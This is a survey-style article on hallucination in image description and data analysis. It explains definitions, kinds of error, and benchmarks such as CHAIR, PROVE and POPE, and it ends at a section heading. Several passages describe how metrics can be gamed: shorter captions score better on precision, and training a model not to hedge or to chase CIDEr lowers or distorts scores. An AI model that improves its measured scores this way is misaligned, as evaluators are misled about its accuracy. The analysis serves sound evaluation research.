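# Hallucination in Image Description and Data Analysis: When AI Models Report What Their Input Does Not Contain

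## What counts as reporting something absent from the input

AI models that describe images or analyse data sometimes report things that their input does not contain, which is usually called hallucination. A model may describe an object that is not in the photograph or report a number that is not in the table. In the extreme case, which some researchers call a mirage, it describes the contents of an image that nobody supplied.

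For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 answers to questions about images and asked people to mark the errors. In a typical case, a question in French asked what the black sheep in a photograph was doing. The model answered that the sheep was grazing and that one could see its head bent towards the lawn. All three annotators who compared the answer with the photograph marked the black sheep as absent.

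Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give an example that also applies to spreadsheets. A small table of basketball results lists wins, losses and points for the Houston Rockets and the Denver Nuggets, with Houston at 18 wins and 5 losses. One sentence written from this table gives Houston's record as 18–4. Another adds that Houston "has won two straight games and six of their last seven". The 18–4 record misstates a number in the table, but the winning streak has no basis in it, because the table doesn't record the order of Houston's wins and losses.

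### How the models produce their answers

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. It usually has two main parts, an image encoder and a language model. The encoder is a neural network that cuts the picture into a grid of small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A picture of 336 × 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder adjusts each vector using the others, so the vector for a patch of brown fur depends partly on whether the patches around it look like a horse or a coat. A small connecting network then converts the vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words.

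The language model receives one long sequence, made up of the image vectors and the user's question. From this it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. If *v* is the image, *q* the question and *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁ the answer so far, each step computes

P(*y*ₜ | *v*, *q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

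The next word may depend on several things, including the image, and nothing in the formula forces it to depend much on the image. After the words "the black sheep is", "grazing" is a likely continuation for almost any photograph. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), published by the US standards institute NIST, says more generally that such models approximate the statistics of their training data, and that the same process produces both accurate and inaccurate sentences.

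One of two ways to have a model analyze data is to paste a small table into the conversation. The model reads the cells as text and generates its answer word by word, as it would with any other text. If the user asks for the average of a column, the model predicts that too, unless it writes out the sum.

The other route is to use a data-analysis agent, a language model that answers questions about a dataset, usually by writing a short program. A separate interpreter runs the program on the file and returns the printed result, which the model uses to write its answer. Running the code makes the arithmetic reliable, but the model may have seen only the first five rows and one average, and it still writes its answer by predicting words. It may have averaged the wrong column, or it may add a remark that no line of code tested. So the "input" for such an answer has to include everything the model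 received for the task: the file or image, the tool output and the user's text.

### Support by the input and truth about the world

In image description and data analysis, a hallucination is a claim that the model presents as read from the input but that the input does not support. A claim that the input supports is called grounded.

The words "presented as read from the input" exclude fiction that the user asked for and general knowledge offered as such. They also determine which part of the input must support a claim. The mistaken question about the black sheep was itself part of the input, but the answer said that one can *see* the animal's head, so the photograph has to support that claim.

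Some definitions also cover claims that are false regardless of the input. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, count content that is "factually incorrect, logically contradictory, or fabricated without a reliable grounding basis". For text, however, faithfulness to the source is by far the most common standard, according to *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 64 evaluations in which people checked machine-written text for hallucinations, including text based on tables but not on images. Only seven papers checked output against outside knowledge, while the standard was unclear in eleven and five gave no definition. In medical imaging, *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes existing definitions as inconsistent and in some cases contradictory.

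Support and truth vary independently, as two sentences about the Houston table make plain.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| The table supports it | "Houston scored 108 points", and Houston did | "Houston scored 108 points", copied correctly from a table in which a clerk had typed 108 for 106 |
| The table does not support it | "Houston has won two straight games", and by luck or from memory this is right | "Houston has won two straight games", although Houston lost its previous game |

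The cases in each row share the same sentence and table and differ only in what is true in the world. Someone who has only the table can therefore tell which row a claim belongs in, but not which column. Hallucination, as defined above, covers the whole bottom row. The clerk's typing error is a real problem for anyone who relies on the answer, but the error is in the data, and a model that copied the figure did what the user asked.

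Researchers disagree about how to treat claims that are true but unsupported by the input. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give an example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. A news article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London did not give the year of the election. A model's one-sentence summary correctly put it in 2016, as did the journalist's own summary. The model also named the candidate as "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", but there is no Conservative MP of that name. Maynez and colleagues argue that additions like "2016" are acceptable because good summaries draw on background knowledge. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) followed this approach and separated factual hallucinations from non-factual ones.

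Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the hallucinations that added outside information were wrong, which gives some reason for caution about accepting such additions. Their annotators judged 2,000 machine-written and 500 journalist-written summaries of 500 BBC articles. The summarization systems are very old, and the ones pretrained on large bodies of text already had the highest share of correct additions, so the error rate for current models is probably a good deal lower. That weakens the practical objection to outside information but doesn't remove it. Somebody who asks what a chart or a scan shows wants to use it as evidence, and a true addition still misstates what the evidence contains. The reader also can't tell from the sentence alone that "2016" is correct and "Goldwin" is wrong.

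### Invention, misperception, inference, hedging and omission

A model can make an unsupported claim by inventing something that has no counterpart in the input or by misperceiving something that is there. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to label an error an invention if the thing does not exist in the image, and a mischaracterisation if it exists but the answer describes it wrongly. Misread lettering ("SHOP" for "STOP") and wrong counts had their own labels, but both are misperceptions in the broad sense. The same words can be either kind of error, depending on the image. "A red bus" is an invention if the road is empty and a mischaracterisation if there is a van on it. In the Houston example, 18–4 is a misperception and the winning streak is an invention.

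People find the rule hard to apply. Confusion between invention and mischaracterisation was one of the two main sources of disagreement over labels in the sheep dataset. The black sheep is an example. The annotators called it an invention, while a model judge (a language model that grades other models' output) had given it the preliminary label of mischaracterisation. If a photograph shows a white sheep, a model that reports a black one may have invented a sheep or got the colour wrong. A workable test is whether one can point to the thing that the phrase misdescribes. If one can, the error is a mischaracterisation, and a sharper image or a more careful reading might have prevented it, whereas an invention corresponds to nothing in the input that could be examined more carefully.

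Inference is different from both. Suppose a photograph shows a wet street and the answer is "the street is wet, so it has probably rained". The photograph doesn't show rain, but it does show the evidence the answer cites, and that evidence makes rain likely. If a cleaning lorry wetted the street, the conclusion is false but the inference was still fair. Maynez and colleagues likewise exempt anything that a reader can infer from the source. The annotation guidelines for the sheep dataset accept "This is a street in Paris" when the Eiffel Tower stands in the background, but reject "This is a beach in Thailand" for a generic tropical beach. They even accept that a man looks sad because he has lost his job, if the picture shows something like a termination notice and a box of office belongings.

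Deciding how strong the evidence must be takes judgement and sometimes expertise. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) treats statements that are likely but not guaranteed to be true as an open case. A reader's comment under the post gives a medical example. A summary may add that a patient depends on insulin if the record mentions type 1 diabetes, but if the record mentions type 2, the same addition is a hallucination unless the record says so elsewhere. A checker without medical knowledge would probably accept the addition in both cases.

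Hedged guesses fall between inference and invention. Mickus and colleagues regard expressions of uncertainty as desirable and do not count them as errors, but they asked annotators to check whether the image supports the claim that follows a hedge such as "it looks like". This seems right. A hedged claim needs less support than an unhedged one, but it still needs some. "Possibly a terrier" is a reasonable description of a blurred small dog, but nothing in an image of an empty car park supports "There may be a dog nearby".

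Omission is a separate failure from hallucination. An answer that describes a sofa but leaves out the person asleep on it may be useless or dangerous, even if the image supports every sentence. The sheep dataset therefore scores correctness but not coverage. An omission becomes a hallucination only when the answer also claims to be complete, as in "the room is empty".

### Hard cases

When a car is half hidden behind a lorry, it is fair to infer that there is a car and that it has a rear end, because cars nearly always do. Reporting a dent in the hidden door is invention, and so is describing a car that the lorry hides completely and that nothing else in the picture indicates. Inferences from what is usually true are fair only when the picture doesn't show otherwise. One source for the sheep dataset is a set of photographs of unusual things, including three-legged cats. "The cat has four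 legs" is reasonable if the fourth leg could be behind the other three, but it contradicts a photograph that plainly shows only three.

A photograph can support the statement "One of the clouds looks like a face", which describes a shape, but not "A man is looking down from the sky", which claims that a man is present. Viewers may disagree about how good the likeness is, but that is a disagreement about a subjective description. Reiter gives a similar example from tourism, in which a text calls a sight "close" although it is ten kilometres away.

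Suppose a line chart with no notes shows unemployment rising steeply in 2020. The description "Unemployment rose steeply in 2020, the first year of the pandemic" adds background that any reader will recognise as background. But "The chart shows that the pandemic drove up unemployment" is a hallucination, even if economists agree about the cause, because the chart shows only the rise. The same problem is more serious when a model adds true facts from outside a dataset to its analysis of that dataset.

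*An exact answer from the wrong calculation.* An agent asked for the average price averages the delivery charges instead and accurately reports the printed result. The answer presents that number as the average price in the file, so it must be checked against the file, not just the printout, and the file does not support it. This is a misperception, although the error occurred in the code.

A true sentence can still mislead. Reiter quotes a report of a basketball game: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would call any statement a hallucination if it leads readers to believe something untrue. For pictures and data, a narrower definition is enough, in which the claims to check include what an ordinary reader will take a sentence to imply. Here the second sentence implies that Thomas played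 for the Grizzlies, which the box score does not support.

Cases like these are common enough to affect measurements. In the text-only competition *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), five annotators judged each item, and they split on 29–32% of the data. For images, Mickus and colleagues measured how far their annotators agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The score was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers and 0.57 for answers in which human writers had deliberately inserted one error. Any hallucination rate based on human labels reflects some of this disagreement, so a small difference between two models' rates may be less than the difference between the rates two annotators would give the same model.

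The definition also does not account for how much an error matters. Reiter compares two mistakes in the summary of a medical consultation, wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting and wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was. Both are unsupported, but only the first is likely to change the treatment.

### Output that contradicts its source and output that nobody can check against it

An older distinction, common in research on machine-written text, is independent of the one between invention and misperception. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Houston's 18–4 is intrinsic because the table gives 18–5. The winning streak is extrinsic and could be true.

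Maynez and colleagues had earlier used the same two words slightly differently, calling errors intrinsic if they rework information in the document and extrinsic if they bring in information from outside. The two versions usually agree, but they differ on a summary of the London article that called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues class this error as intrinsic because the office and the man both appear in the article. They also note that one cannot tell from the article whether Khan had ever been mayor, which makes the claim extrinsic on Ji and colleagues' wording. Later usage has moved further from these definitions. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) illustrates intrinsic hallucination with a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, an error judged against a correct answer rather than a document from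 the user.

Whether an invented detail contradicts an image or is uncheckable depends on how much the image rules out. A photograph of a fully visible lawn rules out an invented dog on the grass, but not one behind the fence or just outside the frame. Similarly, an invented branch of a company contradicts a table that lists every branch, but is merely uncheckable if the table lists only a sample. Anyone who compares the answer with the input closely enough will find a contradiction. To catch an uncheckable claim, they have to notice that nothing in the input bears on it, which is harder to do and easier to skip.

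### The dispute over the word

"Hallucination" originally had a positive meaning in computer vision. Ji and colleagues trace the term to work that deliberately added plausible detail, for example to sharpen a low-resolution image. Researchers only later used it for objects that a captioning system reported by mistake.

The main objection to the word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the production of false details without any intention to deceive. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) worry in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* that the word stigmatises people who do hallucinate, and suggest "AI misinformation". The Scientific American opinion piece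 *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues for "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, as metaphors from human psychology that explain nothing about the errors.

The objection about experience is fair, but it does not apply to a definition that only compares a sentence with an input. "Confabulation" has its own problem because it already has two technical meanings. NIST uses it for confidently stated false content in general, including output that diverges from the input. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A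 model that invented the same black sheep on every run would be confabulating by NIST's definition but not by the narrower one.

In August 2026, someone asked the Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, to ban "hallucinate" for being an "industry-friendly term". According to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026), the agency seemed open to revisiting its position but not about to change it.

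## Invented objects in free descriptions

When a user asks a model to "describe this image", the request names no object, so the model introduces every object in the description. The benchmark POPE instead asks whether the image contains a specific object, such as a dog. The answers are simpler to score, but they don't show which objects the model would have mentioned without being asked. Free descriptions are harder to score because the model may write anything, and somebody has to compare the text with the picture.

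### Counting objects with CHAIR

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues designed it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) for COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. People had outlined objects of 80 kinds in these photographs and written captions for them. CHAIR compares the words of a model's caption with these outlined objects and human captions, without using the picture itself.

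A program splits the caption into words and makes plurals singular. It then uses a list of synonyms to match the words to the 80 kinds of object, so "player" becomes "person". It also accounts for compounds, so "hot dog" does not count as a dog, and ignores words that match nothing on the list. To determine what the image contains, the program combines the kinds of object that annotators outlined with those that the human captions name. It uses both because people who write captions leave out much of the scene, while the outlines cover dining tables but not the coffee tables that people also call "tables". Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone produced more false alarms.

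A listed object that the caption mentions and that neither source contains counts as hallucinated. CHAIR has a version per object and a version per sentence:

CHAIRᵢ = (hallucinated objects) / (all objects mentioned)

CHAIRₛ = (sentences with a hallucinated object) / (all sentences)

Captions in 2018 were single sentences of about nine words, so CHAIRₛ was simply the share of captions with an invention in them.

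For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The caption mentions three listed objects (person, cell phone, bench), and the bench is not in the photograph, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and CHAIRₛ is 1. A model called TopDown wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which scores 0 on both. Together, the two captions have a CHAIRᵢ of 1/5 and a CHAIRₛ of 1/2.

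The usual caption scores of the time measured how closely a caption resembled human-written ones. On CIDEr, one of the most popular, the caption with the bench scored 0.87 and the accurate one 0.54. A caption that shares enough words with the human captions can score well even if it also mentions objects that aren't in the image.

### The 2018 results

In the main test, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained an invented object, depending on the model. Furniture made up 20–50% of the invented objects, and the dining table was the most common for almost every model. The TopDown model's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% when the test photographs showed pairs of objects that had never appeared together in the training captions.

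Models with better standard scores tended to hallucinate less, but the link was weak for individual captions. Rohrbach and colleagues correlated three standard scores with the absence of invented objects for three models, and the coefficients ranged from 0.17 to 0.32, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Training that rewarded models directly for a high CIDEr score sometimes increased hallucination. It raised TopDown's CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 and the share of its captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Across the five models tested, hallucination increased in three, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in another.

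Combining CHAIR with standard scores improved their correlation with human ratings. Three people rated each of five models' captions for 500 images on a scale from 1 to 5. CIDEr alone correlated with their ratings at 0.28, and CIDEr combined with CHAIRₛ at 0.32. The gain was modest, as one would expect if readers care about much besides invented objects.

### Splitting a description into claims

CHAIR is cheap and gives the same result every time, but an invented windmill costs a model nothing, because windmills are not among the 80 kinds. For the listed objects, CHAIR checks only whether they exist. If the photograph shows one woman with a black phone, "two women are fighting over a red phone" gets a perfect score. This is a large gap. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026), in *HalDec-Bench*, collected human judgements of about 104,000 sentences from machine-written captions, and for many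 models the most common errors were wrong attributes such as colour and texture. (COCO's annotations also contain mistakes of their own, which affect yes-or-no tests even more.)

The usual remedy is to split the description into single claims and check each one. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) contains a plain version of the procedure. A language model breaks "He is tall, thin, and pale" into "He is tall", "He is thin" and "He is pale". A vision-language model then receives the image with the words "True or False?" and one of the claims. From the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False" as its next word, the method computes

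*h* = −log(max(*p*_true − *p*_false, ε)),

where ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the logarithm defined. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give *h* ≈ 0.16, while 0.50 and 0.40 give *h* ≈ 2.3. If *h* reaches a set threshold, the claim fails, and a language model rewrites the caption without it.

The share of claims that pass can serve as a score for the description, but this requires a criterion for passing. Under the prompt in *BalCapRL* (2026), a claim passes if it is true and a person could physically point to the thing in the image. "The mood is festive" fails even if it is true, because a person can't point to a mood.

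Evaluators also have to choose what to check a caption's claims against. Even a detailed human description leaves out some true details, so a judge that has only the description will reject correct claims. If the judge has only the image, it may make the same misreading as the model that wrote the caption. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (2024) compared an existing method of each kind with a new method that uses both, and the new method agreed best with human judgements.

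### Scene graphs and PROVE

*Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROVE, a benchmark that does not rely on a judge's overall verdict. It starts from 5,000 photographs with careful human descriptions averaging 136 words. A language model had already turned each description into a scene graph, a structured list of about 41 small facts. A fact can be an object ("puppy"), a property ("puppy, count 4") or a relation between two objects.

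GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote 10 to 15 questions and answers per image, each with a short program that looks up the answer in the graph. For "How many puppies are in the image?" the program finds the entry for the puppy and returns its count. A question stayed in the benchmark only if its program returned the expected answer. This step removed about 28% of the questions, and further filters removed around half of the rest, leaving 10,600. Annotators checked a sample of 170 and accepted 98% of the answers.

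The programs only vet the questions. To score a model's reply, a language model breaks it into small facts of the same kind, and two fractions follow:

helpfulness = (facts of the correct answer that the reply contains) / (facts of the correct answer)

truthfulness = (facts in the reply that the graph or the image supports) / (facts in the reply)

The helpfulness score excludes facts already given in the question. For truthfulness, a separate model checks the image for any stated fact that the graph doesn't contain. For example, the reply "There are four labradoodle puppies" scores 100% on both because it includes the one fact the question asked for and all its facts are supported. Prabhu and colleagues contrast this with a model judge that has only a brief caption about four puppies on a rug. That judge gives the same reply 1 out of 5 because the caption doesn't mention the breed.

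### Saying less to score better

CHAIR and PROVE's truthfulness both measure precision, the share of what the model said that is right. A model can improve its precision by saying less. Suppose a photograph contains ten listed objects, and three models describe it:

| Description | Objects mentioned | Invented | CHAIRᵢ | Share of the ten objects mentioned (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
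| Very short | 2 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Detailed and more careful | 9 | 1 | 11% | 80% |

The last of the three descriptions is the real improvement on the first, because it halves the number of invented objects and still mentions all the real ones that the first did. The very short description has the best CHAIR score, so this improvement is visible only when recall is reported alongside CHAIR.

Something similar happens in real attempts to reduce hallucination. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) presents a method that lowered CHAIR, but it also shortened the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words and reduced recall from 0.78 to 0.70. The paper reports this tradeoff and claims only to reduce hallucination, not to improve captions. Setting a maximum length for both versions of the model didn't settle whether shorter captions explained the lower CHAIR,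 because the modified version still wrote shorter captions within the limit.

Error rates per caption are especially sensitive to caption length. If each mention of an object has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a caption that mentions three objects has a 14% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.95³), and one that mentions twenty has a 64% chance, even though the model is equally accurate per mention in both cases.

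Objects mentioned later in a caption also seem less likely to be real than those mentioned early. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that real objects become rarer and invented ones more frequent as a caption goes on. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026), the model InstructBLIP hallucinated about ten times as much in long captions as in short ones. Rohrbach and colleagues had found no clear relation between average caption length and hallucination across models, but their captions were all short.

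Longer descriptions are not always less accurate per word. *EVA-Cap* (2026) reports a training method that made video descriptions cover more events. Total errors rose, but errors per 1,000 tokens barely changed (8.2 before and 8.1 after). Adding a reward for precision then made the descriptions shorter and reduced total errors. But the model also missed more, and errors per 1,000 tokens rose to 8.9, so the lower total did not mean the descriptions were more accurate.

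Beyond some length, extra words in a description are probably not worth the risk of inventing objects. *CaptionQA* (2025) measures how well a caption can replace its image for answering questions. Long captions did much better than short ones, but captions of 510 words scored only 75.7%, compared with 75.5% for captions of 355 words.

Of the twelve models tested on PROVE, GPT-4o was the most helpful, at 57.9%, with a truthfulness of 85.7%. LLaVA-1.5, a small and older open model, was the most truthful, at 87.3%, but its helpfulness was only 50.5%. When asked what was on a tree, LLaVA-1.5 said there was a birdhouse. GPT-4o added that there was a round object inside with a chain hanging from it, "a clock or a barometer", which raised its helpfulness score and lowered its truthfulness score. The two models differed in truthfulness by 2.6 points on questions that asked for a description and by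 1.0 on questions that asked for something specific, which is consistent with the idea that open-ended requests leave more room for error.

Across the twelve models in Prabhu and colleagues' results, the correlation between helpfulness and truthfulness was 0.1, which is close to zero and, if anything, positive. The least helpful model also had the second-lowest truthfulness. Prabhu and colleagues call the relationship a trade-off, but their figures suggest that a model doesn't have to give up a fixed amount of truthfulness for each gain in helpfulness, and that it can do badly on both.

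Readers differ in how much error they will accept for more detail. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people differed over whether they wanted image captions to be complete or correct. This is a reason to publish precision and recall separately instead of as one combined number.

### Mentions that are not claims

CHAIR treats the word "dog" in the caption "there is no dog" as a claim that there is a dog, and counts a hallucination if the photograph has none. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, examined how often captions mention an object without asserting that it is present. They collected 25,497 mentions of COCO objects from the captions of five open models. GPT-4o, working from the text alone, labelled each mention by whether it asserted that the object was present. Two people rechecked 250 of the mentions and agreed with GPT-4o's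 labels about 91% of the time.

Mentions that don't claim an object is in the image fall into four kinds. The table shows the share of each kind that CHAIR counts as hallucinations, with the range across the five models. It also covers THRONE, a later measure that uses a language model to determine whether a caption implies that an object exists.

| Kind of mention | Example | CHAIR | THRONE |
|---|---|---|---|
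| Hedged | "possibly a remote control" | 49–59% | 55–62% |
| Depicted | "a painting of a ship" | 36–52% | 58–66% |
| Purpose | "a bench for people to sit on" | 34–38% | 29–62% |
| Denied | "no cars are visible" | 30–68% | 0–14% |

CHAIR's shares are well below 100% only because the object is often in the photograph anyway. THRONE handles most denials correctly but does worse than CHAIR on depicted objects.

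Mentions that assert nothing are rare, and for older models they hardly matter. They make up 1.3% of LLaVA-1.5's mentions, while 28.2% of the objects it asserts are absent from the image. In the four newer models, the share of asserted objects that are absent falls to 5.7–8.9%, and the share of mentions that assert nothing rises to 4.2–5.0%.

Out of 1,000 mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the newer models, 50 assert nothing, but CHAIR counts 49% of these, or about 25, as hallucinations. The other 950 include 63 real hallucinations (6.6%). CHAIR counts only 68% of those, or about 43, because it also accepts objects named in the human captions. So about 25 of the 68 hallucinations that CHAIR reports, or 37%, are not claims. This share is 28–37% across the four newer models and about 2% for LLaVA-1.5. CHAIR has therefore become less valid as models have improved, and a developer could now lower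 a model's CHAIR noticeably just by training it not to hedge.

Automatic detectors, which flag doubtful words in a caption, have the same weakness. Most use signals from inside the model that wrote the caption. Hsu and colleagues tested twelve detectors, each set to flag 10% of correct mentions. All twelve flagged too many of the mentions that assert nothing, at rates from 14% to 80%. Additional training examples largely fixed this for LLaVA-1.5. For the newer models, a similar correction took five to ten times as many examples, and the detectors then caught fewer real hallucinations.

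These phrases should not all be exempt from checking. "No cars are visible" is false if there is a car, and "a painting of a ship" is an invention if there is no painting. Hedges such as "possibly a bird" are harder to judge. Hsu and colleagues treat them as asserting nothing, though they say that this is a convention. By the definition used here, a hedged guess still needs some support in the image, so some of the hedges they exempt are hallucinations. Claim-by-claim checking can handle all these cases in principle, since "there are no cars" is itself a testable claim. This works only if the model that splits the caption preserves the "no" and the judge correctly assesses whether the claim is true.

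### How reliable model judges are

Having people check captions is slow and expensive. For one recent benchmark, a company charged 12 yuan to check a long caption without errors and 17 yuan for one with errors. Most methods that check captions claim by claim therefore use a model as the judge.

Saito and colleagues tested how well this works. Ten models wrote detailed captions, and human annotators marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or impossible to decide (for example, because it mentioned a smell or an object too small to make out). Various models, used as judges, then scored each decidable sentence from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted the image. The study measured each judge by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct sentence higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A judge that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 50%.

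| Judge | Captions by ShareGPT | Captions by GPT-4o | Captions by GPT-5 | Captions by Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 |

The judges were fairly good at spotting errors in captions from ShareGPT, an older captioning model that made an error in 26.6% of its sentences. They did much worse on captions from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which made errors in 6.5% of their sentences, because those errors were subtle. Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge on average, but it performed close to chance on its own captions. Saito and colleagues tested more models and confirmed that judges are worse at spotting errors in text they wrote themselves.

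A mediocre judge distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a judge catches 70% of wrong sentences and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. If a model errs in 26.6% of its sentences, the judge will reject 26%, which happens to be about right. If a model errs in 6.5%, the judge will reject 14%, and two thirds of the rejected sentences will be correct. The fourfold difference between the models shrinks to less than twofold. The judge's error rates here are hypothetical, but any judge with a fixed rate of false alarms has this problem, and it gets worse as the captions get better.

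Judges also tend to accept sentences from the beginning of a caption, right or wrong, although they receive each sentence separately and without its position. This may be because those sentences are often generic overviews. Judges miss errors in counts and in which way something is facing particularly often. Averaging the scores of two judges helped in most cases. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that the judge Llama 4 rated highest, the share of wrong sentences fell to 5%.

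Other tests also found weaknesses in model judges. Prabhu and colleagues compared three model judges with human ratings of truthfulness and found correlations of 0.20 to 0.32, against 0.57 for PROVE's method. However, the judges were small models, and PROVE overestimated truthfulness by 11%. In the study with the black sheep, Mickus and colleagues used the model Gemma 3 as a judge. Many of the answers it flagged as hallucinations were not, and it missed many hallucinations in answers chosen at random.

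### Marking the wrong words in long captions

In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify the exact words that are wrong in an image description, since knowing only that a 200-word description contains an error is of limited use. Gemini 3 Pro described 1,000 images, 200 each of nature scenes, charts, software screens, film frames and posters, in captions that averaged just over 200 words. Annotators then corrected only the factual errors, so the wrong words can be marked automatically by comparing the two versions.

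The share of captions with at least one error depended heavily on the kind of image. It was 26% for nature scenes, 41% for charts, 68% for software screens, 88% for film frames and 90% for posters. The film captions had about three errors each. Wang and colleagues chose images that were likely to cause errors, so the same rates should not be expected in ordinary use.

Each model had to copy out a caption and put tags around the wrong words. Its precision (*P*) is the share of the words it tagged that the annotators had also marked, and its recall (*R*) is the share of the words they marked that it also tagged. The F1 score combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. The open model Qwen3.5-397B did best, with a precision of 0.15, a recall of 0.16 and an average F1 of 0.13. Misread lettering was the easiest error to find, and Gemini 3 Pro tagged 40% of those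 words. Most models tagged less than 15% of the words that gave wrong spatial relations. The caption for one Mac screenshot listed a Safari browser icon that wasn't there, and most models missed the error, presumably because a Mac normally has one.

Wang and colleagues made a second set of captions with artificial errors. One model inserted mistakes into the corrected captions, another tried to spot them without the image, and only the mistakes the second model missed stayed in. Even so, models found these far more easily than the real ones. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 was 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4's was 0.45 and 0.07. The scoring required exact word matches, which is strict, but this applied to both sets and so can't by itself explain the difference. The models ranked much the same on both sets (a rank correlation of 0.86). Inserted errors are therefore good enough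 for choosing between judges, but scores on them greatly overstate how many real errors a judge will catch.

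## Saying yes to objects that are not there

Object hallucination means reporting objects that are absent from an image. The most direct way to test a model for it is to ask "Is there a dog in the image?" when there is no dog. The replies are easy to score, but choosing which absent objects to ask about is hard. Nearly every kind of object is absent from any given photograph, and few models will answer yes when asked about an implausible one, such as a zebra in a kitchen.

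### How POPE works

The standard test of this kind is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They wanted a steadier measure than CHAIR, whose scores depended heavily on the wording of the request. When they asked the model LLaVA for "a short caption", 10.5% of the objects it mentioned were invented, compared with 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description".

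POPE uses 500 photographs from COCO and asks six questions about each. Three concern objects that COCO's annotators marked as present, and three concern objects they did not mark. There are three versions of the test, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

- *Random*: any of COCO's 80 kinds of object that the photograph lacks.
- *Popular*: the kinds that are most common in the whole collection but missing from this photograph.
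- *Adversarial*: the kinds that most often appear alongside the objects in this photograph but are missing from it.

If an image shows a desk with a keyboard and a screen but no mouse, the random version might include a question about a zebra, the popular version one about a person, and the adversarial version one about a mouse. Each version has 3,000 questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes".

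Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Recall is the share of objects in the image for which the model answers yes, and precision is the share of its yes answers that are correct. POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall, as in the tests of caption errors. Li, Du and colleagues also report how often each model answers yes. The table gives their results, in percent, for four open models from 2023.

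| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, popular | Accuracy, adversarial | F1, adversarial | "Yes" answers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 81.4 | 74.4 | 78.5 | 69.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| LLaVA | 54.4 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 99.1 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |

The two better models did worse as the absent objects became more plausible. LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT answered yes to almost every question, so the choice of absent objects had little effect on their results.

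### The model that always says yes

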